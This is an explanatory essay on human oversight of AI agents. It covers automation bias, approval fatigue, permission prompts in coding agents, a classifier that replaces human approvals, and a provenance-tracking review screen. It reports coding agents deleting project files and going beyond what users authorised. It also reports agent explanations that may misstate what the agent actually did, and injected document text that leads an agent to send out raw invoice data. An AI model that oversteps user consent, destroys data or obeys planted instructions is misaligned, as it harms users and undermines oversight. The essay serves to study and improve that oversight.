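# Human review at the point where AI agents hand over a decision

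## What a person must do when a machine hands over a decision

In human review of AI agents, a person approves, corrects or refuses what an agent proposes before it takes effect. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in many steps, without a person specifying each one, and can use tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. Companies that sell agents, companies that use them and legislators all rely on human review, usually called keeping a "human in the loop", to catch agents' mistakes. But a person can be in the loop and still miss every mistake. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents weaken the attention and skill their overseers need.

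A handoff is the point at which a machine stops and a person must decide before anything further happens. Suppose a company receives an invoice for £18,400. One agent reads the invoice, another compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note, and a third looks up the supplier's bank account. An orchestrator, the agent that divides a task among other agents and merges what they return, turns their findings into one combined result, which is to pay the supplier £18,400 today. The software then stops and shows a clerk the supplier's name, the amount, the word "matched" and two buttons. No money moves until the clerk, who is the reviewer, presses one of them. If a single agent had only asked for permission to carry out one stated action, its request would be an approval prompt.

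The system behind the clerk's screen also keeps a trace, which records the agents' steps, tool calls and stated reasons. The trace may show that the account number came from an email last Tuesday and not from the supplier file, but that line can be hard to find. Mitchell and colleagues write that agents produce reasoning text, tool choices, plans and exchanges between components faster than anyone can review them. They also point out that an agent's explanation of its reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. An "account verified" entry in the trace is therefore not proof that an agent checked the account.

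The company could instead have someone monitor the agents as they work through the day's invoices and halt them when something looks wrong, or audit fifty released payments against the paperwork at the end of the month. These roles differ in how much an objection can still achieve. The clerk who approves payments at the handoff can keep the money in the account. The person monitoring can stop further payments but not one already made, and the auditor can ask the bank for the money back and change the procedure. Approval therefore seems the safest place for a person, but it takes up somebody's attention on every request, harmful or not, and it cannot undo what an agent has already done. If an agent overwrote the supplier's record while preparing its recommendation, refusing the payment does not restore the record, which is one reason Mitchell and colleagues want supervision during the work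 as well as at the end of it.

### What a refusal requires

Rubber-stamping means approving a decision without an examination that could have led to a refusal. A clerk who looks at the screen for a full minute is still rubber-stamping if that examination could not have led to a refusal.

Suppose the account on the £18,400 invoice belongs to a fraudster who wrote to the company posing as the supplier. The name, the amount and the word "matched" are all correct, but none of them helps the clerk detect the fraud. To have any chance of catching it, the clerk needs to see the old account number next to the new one, and the source of the change. The clerk also needs time. If 200 payments are waiting and the bank's cut-off is two hours away, the clerk has an average of 36 seconds for each, which is too short for a phone call to the supplier. Finally, the clerk needs to be competent enough to know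 that a changed account is a common sign of fraud, and to ring the number in the old file, not the one in the email.

Last, the clerk needs the authority to say no, which is easy to grant on paper but harder to grant in practice. Mitchell and colleagues, following earlier work on oversight, say that reviewers must want to do the job well, be competent to do it and be rewarded for doing it well. They would not give the job to anyone who benefits from an approval, and they would drop productivity targets that penalise scrutiny. A clerk whose bonus depends on the number of payments released per day can refuse a payment, but earns less by doing so.

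Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for missing another. A clerk who can see only a name and an amount cannot review a payment any better with ten more minutes, and one who has the full file but only 36 seconds per payment has no time to use it. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, now require that overseers be able to interpret and override a system's output, but Mitchell and colleagues find that governance frameworks barely address whether a person can realistically do so at each decision.

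### Two rates and what a reviewer learns from them

Two rates measure how well a person reviews requests. The unsafe approval rate is the share of requests warranting refusal that the reviewer approves. The legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer approves. Both are needed because a reviewer could get a perfect score on the first by refusing everything, or on the second by approving everything.

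In a hypothetical set of 1,000 payment requests, 20 are harmful. The clerk catches half of these and wrongly refuses 5% of the other 980.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| All | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

The unsafe approval rate is 50% and the legitimate approval rate is 95%. Scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players of a game about approving agents' commands let through roughly one threat in three, though some of the prompts lacked context that the players needed. The clerk makes 941 right decisions (10 correct refusals and 931 correct approvals), fewer than the 980 that someone would make by approving every request without looking. The clerk may still be well worth employing, because the review stops 10 harmful payments and mistakenly refuses 49 legitimate ones. It is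 therefore worthwhile whenever preventing one harmful payment outweighs about five needless delays plus the working time. That is clearly so when £18,400 is at stake, but may not be for an action that anyone can undo in a minute.

Of the clerk's 59 refusals, 49 were mistakes, and each of those probably leads to a complaint from a supplier or a colleague. The 10 harmful payments that got through may surface months later, or never. The feedback that reaches the clerk can influence even a diligent one, because it accurately shows that most refusals are wrong.

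Suppose the clerk responds by refusing less, and now catches only 2 of the 20 harmful requests while wrongly refusing 1% of the rest. About 10 of the roughly 12 refusals are then mistaken, which is the same proportion as before. The job seems to be going better because complaints have fallen from 49 to 10, but the company has made eight more harmful payments. The clerk can reduce the proportion of mistaken refusals only by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which depends on the information and competence described above.

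Better agents make this problem worse. If only 2 requests in 1,000 are harmful and the clerk reviews as in the table, one refusal in 51 is justified.

### Automation bias, complacency and situation awareness

A reviewer may also fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to miss what the machine did not flag (an error of omission). When a person accepts a machine's wrong output as a result, this is called overreliance. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat the bias as a threat to the whole idea of a human in the loop, because it erodes the user's ability to meaningfully control the system.

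A related problem is complacency, in which the operator checks too little because the machine has usually been right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as they do for a clerk who is also answering the phone. Meanwhile, the operator loses situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding the circumstances that bear on the decision. A clerk who matches invoices by hand knows which suppliers have changed banks this year, but one who reads "matched" two hundred times a day does not, and so has less to compare the next recommendation with.

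In an early experiment measuring the bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of eight minutes and twenty seconds. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an on-screen aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid was right for 88 events, stayed silent for six, and for the other six gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that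 the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate, so they could settle any doubt with one look at the right part of the screen.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the mean number of misses implies 59%.) The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%). Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

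Over all 100 events, though, the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided group. A company that compared total errors before and after introducing such an aid would correctly conclude that it had helped. But the harm occurs in the few cases where the machine fails, which are the only cases where the company needs a reviewer.

The students followed the machine even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events and that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. This casts doubt on the usefulness of the standard notice that an AI system can make mistakes, since these students already believed that. Students who felt that they could offload responsibility to the aid made more errors of both sorts.

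Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a trial with pilots, which suggests that these findings are not limited to undergraduates taking part for course credit. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a cockpit alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots could check five other indicators of fire, and the experimenters had reminded them of these beforehand. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

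In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested a second crew member, an instruction that participants must verify what the aid told them, and the word "Verify" on the screen beside each of the aid's instructions. None of these measurably reduced errors of omission or commission. The second crew member also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a second signatory at a company may have other work. With only 48 crews of each size, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the second person, but a company that relies on a second signature needs a large benefit. Teaching people about the two errors and how they arise reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission.

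### Bainbridge's argument

These experiments lasted about an hour. A slower process sets in over years, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic account of it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants, started from how designers divide the work. They automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which is watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

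Taking over requires manual skill and a working knowledge of the process, and both decay without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore have become effectively inexperienced. But the operator takes over when the process is misbehaving and needs unusual actions, which requires better than average ability. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by a sudden alarm has to act on whatever information is in view.

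Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, according to laboratory work Bainbridge cites. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the human monitor cannot check its decisions as they happen, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The first generation of monitors relies on what it learned doing the job manually, experience the next generation will not have. She concludes that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

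Bainbridge's argument draws on plant experience and earlier studies, and not all of it applies to a clerk. An aircraft has to stay in the air while somebody works out what is wrong, whereas a payment can wait until tomorrow and refusing it takes no manual skill. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Her point about knowledge does apply to a clerk. Someone who has never matched an invoice by hand does not know what a wrong one looks like, and extra time at the handoff will not teach them.

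Her remedies also apply to AI agents. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if their managers reject that idea. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want reviewers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. She also held that when a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

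The two works disagree about one remedy. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' output to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also cited a study in which performance fell with computer aid because operators still made every decision themselves and had to do the checking as well. Planted errors would at least teach the clerk that refusing is right more often. If the company adds 30 of them to the 1,000 requests in the table and the clerk still catches half of everything harmful, the clerk makes 25 justified refusals and 49 mistaken ones, so one refusal in three is right instead of one in six. If the company tells the clerk afterwards which errors it planted, the clerk has less reason to blame the agents for them.

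## Permission prompts in coding agents

The clerk in the payment example decides once per invoice, but a developer who works with a coding agent may get hundreds of approval prompts in one session, most of them about small steps in an unfinished task. A coding agent writes and changes software, largely through shell commands, which are typed instructions that can build a program, move a file or erase a disk. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, asked most users by default to approve every file write and every shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this setting purposefully conservative.

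The prompt shows the command and typically lets the user run it, run it and skip future prompts for similar commands, or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the designs in use and concludes that most prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line, the design that gives the user the least information for deciding.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. The permission prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for the old and new words. One option was to let Codex run `sed -i`, which edits files in place, without asking again. A user who chose it to change one word would also have permitted in-place edits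 to other files.

A developer who reads every word of a permission prompt may still not learn what the command will do. `cargo build` is the ordinary way to build a program written in Rust, but if the program depends on a malicious package, the command can run a script that reads the developer's private login key. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. To judge either request, the developer has to open other files.

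Zhong and colleagues tested this with eleven small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to check code for faults deleted source files. Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten projects; in the eleventh, it took the program apart first and asked the user. Codex asked each time whether it could run the command outside its sandbox, a confined area of the machine. The researchers did not count these questions as successes because the prompt named the command without revealing the damage. A script answered all the prompts, so the experiment tests what agents disclose but does not show how people would have responded.

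### Damage reports and developers' habits

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness without demonstrated harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, so nobody was reviewing the agent's actions. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to support a decision. A few reports fall under both.

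Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to approval fatigue, in which people who get too many prompts stop paying attention to them or turn them off. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. Among the cases of harm or attack with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover.

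The reports cannot show how often review works, since a developer who refuses a harmful command has no damage to report. Failures in the software that runs the agent and enforces its permissions contributed to 218 reports, more than the user did, and the model's mistakes contributed to 168.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and outside tools.

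Developers who carefully read the code an agent writes were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the code afterwards does not replace reviewing the agent's actions, because an agent that has copied a password leaves no sign of it in the program it was writing.

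Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved agents' actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suspected that this was because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more freely, but the association remained after they adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed code were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close review. All of these findings are self-reported, and people may understate their carelessness.

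### Anthropic's test of people against a classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier takes over most approvals from the user. The classifier is a language model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study.

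The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The unsafe approval rate was therefore 86% for people and 11% for the classifier. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

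| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check whatever the classifier let through would have added very little in this test. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. People who saw fewer prompts might have been more alert, but the study did not test that arrangement.

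The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized.

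The setting probably affected the results in both directions. Testers have no project to lose and may assume that a paid study will not let anyone destroy anything important, which would make them less careful than they are at work. Knowing they are being evaluated would make them more careful. Anthropic calls the testers professional but does not describe their programming experience. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what developers catch in their own code.

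Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gains if agents work longer without stopping. It published the results in its announcement of the new default, which also claimed that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). It does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused, so the experiment gives only one of the two rates needed to judge a reviewer. Still, the setting would need a very large effect to reverse a result of 800 to six, at least for commands whose danger is clear from their text.

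Anthropic's testers, who had other work to do, let through six in seven dangerous commands. Players of the command-approval game described earlier, whose only task was to judge commands, let through about one in three. The comparison is loose because the commands and the people differed, but it fits the earlier finding about complacency and competing tasks.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

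Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot establish this. If 3% of commands deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, and so does someone who refuses 3% at random. If only one command in a thousand deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, and a 97% approval rate would suggest that users refuse too often.

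A planted error removes this ambiguity because whoever planted it knows the right answer. The danger has to be visible in the prompt, or approval shows only that the reviewer lacked information. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous. Of 1,053 people, 910 approved such a command, so most of them either did not examine it or could not recognise the danger. Either way, their approval offered no protection. One planted command per person is weak evidence about any individual, since a careful tester can have a lapse.

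Users' settings are also better evidence than the approval rate, because they show when users have stopped reviewing certain commands altogether. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any program written in Python or another scripting language, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

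Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, while the same users approve 97% of single actions, so they evidently do read plans and object to some. This may be partly because a plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and because rejecting it at the outset saves effort later. But plans are also more likely than single actions to be unwanted. Someone who rejects a plan may prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans users would catch.

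The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that most objections are of this kind. Developers stepped in mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. Reviewing the plan can't replace reviewing the commands either, because nothing binds the agent to its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers nevertheless treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

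### A classifier in the reviewer's place

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project without review by the classifier, since these actions either change nothing or leave changes that the developer can inspect and undo. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest approval rules, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

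The classifier makes a quick first pass to flag anything suspicious, then a slower second pass to reason about what it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It must decide whether an action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorised it. If a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent starts deleting branches from the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

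A block does not usually stop the work, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If there is no user to ask, it shuts the agent down. The weakness of this rule is that it counts only blocks, so a command that the classifier wrongly allows still runs without anyone being asked.

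In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases came partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people had caught some of them.

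In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A careful user would do better because they know what they meant by the instruction. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with the experiment, because the people compared with the classifier were mostly not being careful.

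Anthropic's other evidence for auto mode is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety monitoring had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 720 attacks in which hidden instructions tried to hijack the agent. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off and no other safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so nearly all of the protection came from the models' own resistance. In a test by Apollo Research, a safety company, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

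### Supporting the reviewer instead

Mitchell and colleagues start from the same fatigue but conclude that reviewers are inattentive largely because of how companies build agents. A developer using an agent has to pursue a goal, authorise steps, check results and foresee side effects all at once, and each further prompt makes this harder. They summarise the effect as "oversight degrades the overseer", and want companies to give the reviewer's needs the same priority as the agent's abilities.

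They also describe a feedback loop as a risk, though they do not demonstrate it. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, a tired user who approves whatever reads smoothly teaches the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, supports one step of this argument. It warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company should not treat them as a sign of what the user wants.

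Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that reviewers get worse, but only within a session, and a break might restore their attention. For evidence of the lasting loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted, Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and on developers' accounts of their own experience.

Besides the measures discussed earlier (practice without AI, changes to incentives and planted errors), they propose several ways to make people think before they approve. A reviewer could record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. To save attention for decisions that need it, a company could set limits within which the agent acts freely, let software check whatever needs no judgement, and group related actions for a person to review together. It could also require breaks,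 rotate reviewers between tasks, and monitor whether reviewers spend less time on each request, disagree less often or stop asking for more information.

Mitchell and colleagues tested none of these proposals. Most come from earlier research, much of it on other kinds of work. For example, their source for the rate of disagreement is a study of doctors' responses to computerised alerts. They mark two ideas as new and therefore untested: tracking whether reviewers request more information when the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's style changes as its user tires. They also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, which gives companies a reason not to build them.

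Some related evidence is discouraging. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, training was the only measure that helped, and it helped only partly. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can reveal inattentive reviewing. It did not test the next step Mitchell and colleagues propose, giving reviewers who miss the errors a break, a different task or more training.

Zhong and colleagues came closest to testing grouped review with a file system they built called YoloFS. It holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and shows which files the agent created, changed or deleted. It interrupts only when the agent touches a file that the user's rules do not cover. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it.

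Once the agent could see the list of changed files, it noticed and undid the damage in eight of the eleven projects with hidden damage, leaving the other three for the user. In one of these three, an installation script had replaced the project's settings, and the agent had judged the new ones safe. A person would therefore have to review the cases where the damage looks like part of the job. Zhong and colleagues used no human reviewers, so nobody knows how many people would have noticed the damage. YoloFS cannot reverse the reading of a secret, so it has to ask permission before the agent reads one.

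A classifier is compatible with much of this, since Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks and limits within which agents act freely. The case for relying on the classifier is strong for obviously dangerous commands. Support for reviewers would have to raise their catch rate from 13.6% to nearly 90% to match the classifier in the same test, and Mitchell and colleagues give no evidence that any of their measures could do so. Their proposals matter more when the decision depends on what the user wanted, because the user knows this and the classifier is weakest at judging it.

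### Code review when the volume doubles

Developers also review each other's finished code, normally reading each pull request before the change becomes part of the shared code. A developer with an agent can produce more pull requests, but a colleague still has to read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at one software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests.

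Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times what it had been, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The share of pull requests that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around 50%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, but approved roughly twice as many without comment after it. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and approved the rest without comment, though they may have read some of those carefully.

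This caused no obvious harm to the company. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature shortly after merging AI-written code. Reviewers also kept scrutinizing AI-written changes, which drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

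He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reversals and quick fixes reflect faults that somebody notices soon. They miss code that has become hard to maintain, and they can miss security holes that stay hidden until someone exploits them. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it, so other companies may see different results.

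Adding AI reviewers may not reduce the workload of human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. He et al. advise companies to set targets for review coverage and depth as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.

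## Approving one action at the end of a long chain of steps

A developer who doubts a shell command can open the script it runs, but some requests raise no doubt because the harm depends on what the agent did several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. The user tells it to send an external auditor only the summary totals. The agent then reads a document whose text leads it to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

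The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A careful reviewer has every reason to approve the request, but doing so would release data that the user wanted to keep in the company. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. It differs from a local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, which a reviewer can recognise from the request itself. Highlighting the recipient in the prompt helps with the payment but not with the invoice, because the invoice is going to the right recipient.

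The whole trace contains the answer, but a reviewer who reads it would have to work out which of the earlier steps matter. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon Web Services advises developers against showing reviewers only the proposed action, which makes review a formality, and against making them search through raw logs.

### How a file's history reaches the reviewer

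Hossain and colleagues built the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which combines a monitor that tracks the agent's actions with a screen for the reviewer. The monitor records each tool call as the agent makes it, including the operation, the exact file and recipient, and the observed effects. It ignores the agent's own description of its work, which may be inaccurate, especially when something has diverted the agent from its task.

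From these records the monitor works out each file's lineage, the record of which earlier data and files it came from. Whenever the agent writes a new file, the monitor gives that file the ancestry of every input the agent used. If z′ is the new file, z₁ to zₖ are its inputs and L(z) is the ancestry of z, the rule is:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file's ancestry includes the full ancestry of each input. Suppose the agent reads the raw rows and a template, writes `draft.csv`, renames the columns and saves the result as `report.csv`. The raw rows are still in the ancestry of `report.csv`, no matter how many files lie in between.

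The rule covers all inputs because the monitor does not determine which ones contributed content to the new file. An agent can reword or rearrange data until it no longer resembles the original. If the monitor omitted an input by mistake, sensitive data could leave with no sign of where it came from.

A file can be derived from the raw rows without containing any of them. For example, the agent has to add up the raw rows to produce a file of totals. A monitor that blocked everything derived from the raw rows would therefore block the file that the user asked for. To avoid this, Hossain and colleagues check a restriction such as "summary totals only" against how the agent derived the file. A record showing that the agent summed the rows, rather than copied them, would support sending the file.

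Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor returns one of three verdicts. If its record of the file's history is incomplete, the verdict is "unknown". If the record is complete and the action would break the user's restriction, the verdict is "violation". Otherwise it is "allowed". Counting unknown cases as allowed would let a file through because nobody had recorded its origin. Counting them as violations would mean accusing the agent without evidence, and reviewers who kept finding nothing wrong would have reason to ignore the next alert. Separating unknown cases from violations also helps the reviewer, who can refuse a violation at once but may be able to settle an unknown case by opening the file.

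Hossain and colleagues do not claim that the verdicts are reliable for tools the monitor has not seen, side effects it does not observe or ambiguous restrictions. The user in the invoice case might or might not count a subtotal for each supplier as a summary total, and no record of the agent's actions can show which.

### Four principles for the content of a handoff

The ledger's screen follows four principles. The first is to restate the user's restriction, so the screen opens with it word for word and the reviewer does not have to remember it. The second is to show the exact action, so a card lists the tool, the file and the recipient as the monitor recorded them. If any of these changes after the review, the software checks again. Without that check, a person could approve one action and the agent could carry out another.

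The third principle is to state the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. Directly above the buttons, the reviewer reads that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. The statement does not call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction. The fourth principle is to link each claim to evidence. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the screen shows where evidence is missing.

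For the £18,400 payment, a screen built on these principles might begin with the company's rule that payments go only to accounts in the supplier file. It would then show the exact account number, with a note that it came from an email last Tuesday and differs from the one on file, and links to the email and the file. The clerk would still have to ring the supplier, but would know from the screen why the call was needed.

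AWS similarly advises showing the reviewer the data sources and possible consequences, but it adds the agent's chain of reasoning, which Hossain and colleagues leave out. The reasoning may help a reviewer understand an honest mistake, but it may also give a plausible explanation for an action the user prohibited.

### What 80 people approved

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface, and made 12 decisions after two practice rounds. This gave 960 decisions, 240 per interface. The scenarios covered email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, in workflows of up to 12 steps. Half of the requests broke the user's restriction.

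| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
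| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The first three interfaces add information step by step. The ledger contains the same facts as the full log in a different arrangement, so comparing the two isolates the effect of organization.

More information reduced the unsafe approval rate by 22.5 percentage points, from 55.0% to 32.5%. Better organization reduced it by a further 8.3 points, or 7.9 after Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the type of task. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so organization may have helped a lot or not at all. Hossain and colleagues give no interval for the effect of information, but one of similar width would exclude zero by a wide margin.

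A company that now shows a short description could therefore expect most of the benefit from adding the restriction and the log. Reviewing would take more effort, however. With the log, the median decision took more than twice as long, and the average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 44.3. The ledger was about as demanding as the log (43.0) but 5.4 seconds faster (interval 0.1 to 11.0). This is the only advantage over the log for which Hossain and colleagues report an interval that excludes zero. The clerk's 36 seconds per payment would be just enough for a typical decision with the ledger but not quite enough with the log.

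Participants also approved fewer legitimate requests with the ledger (85.8%) than with the short description (91.7%), so some of their extra refusals may reflect general suspicion. Suspicion cannot have been the main cause, because unsafe approvals fell by 31 percentage points and legitimate ones by only 6. Legitimate approvals differed between the log and the ledger by two requests out of 120, which is far too small a difference to interpret.

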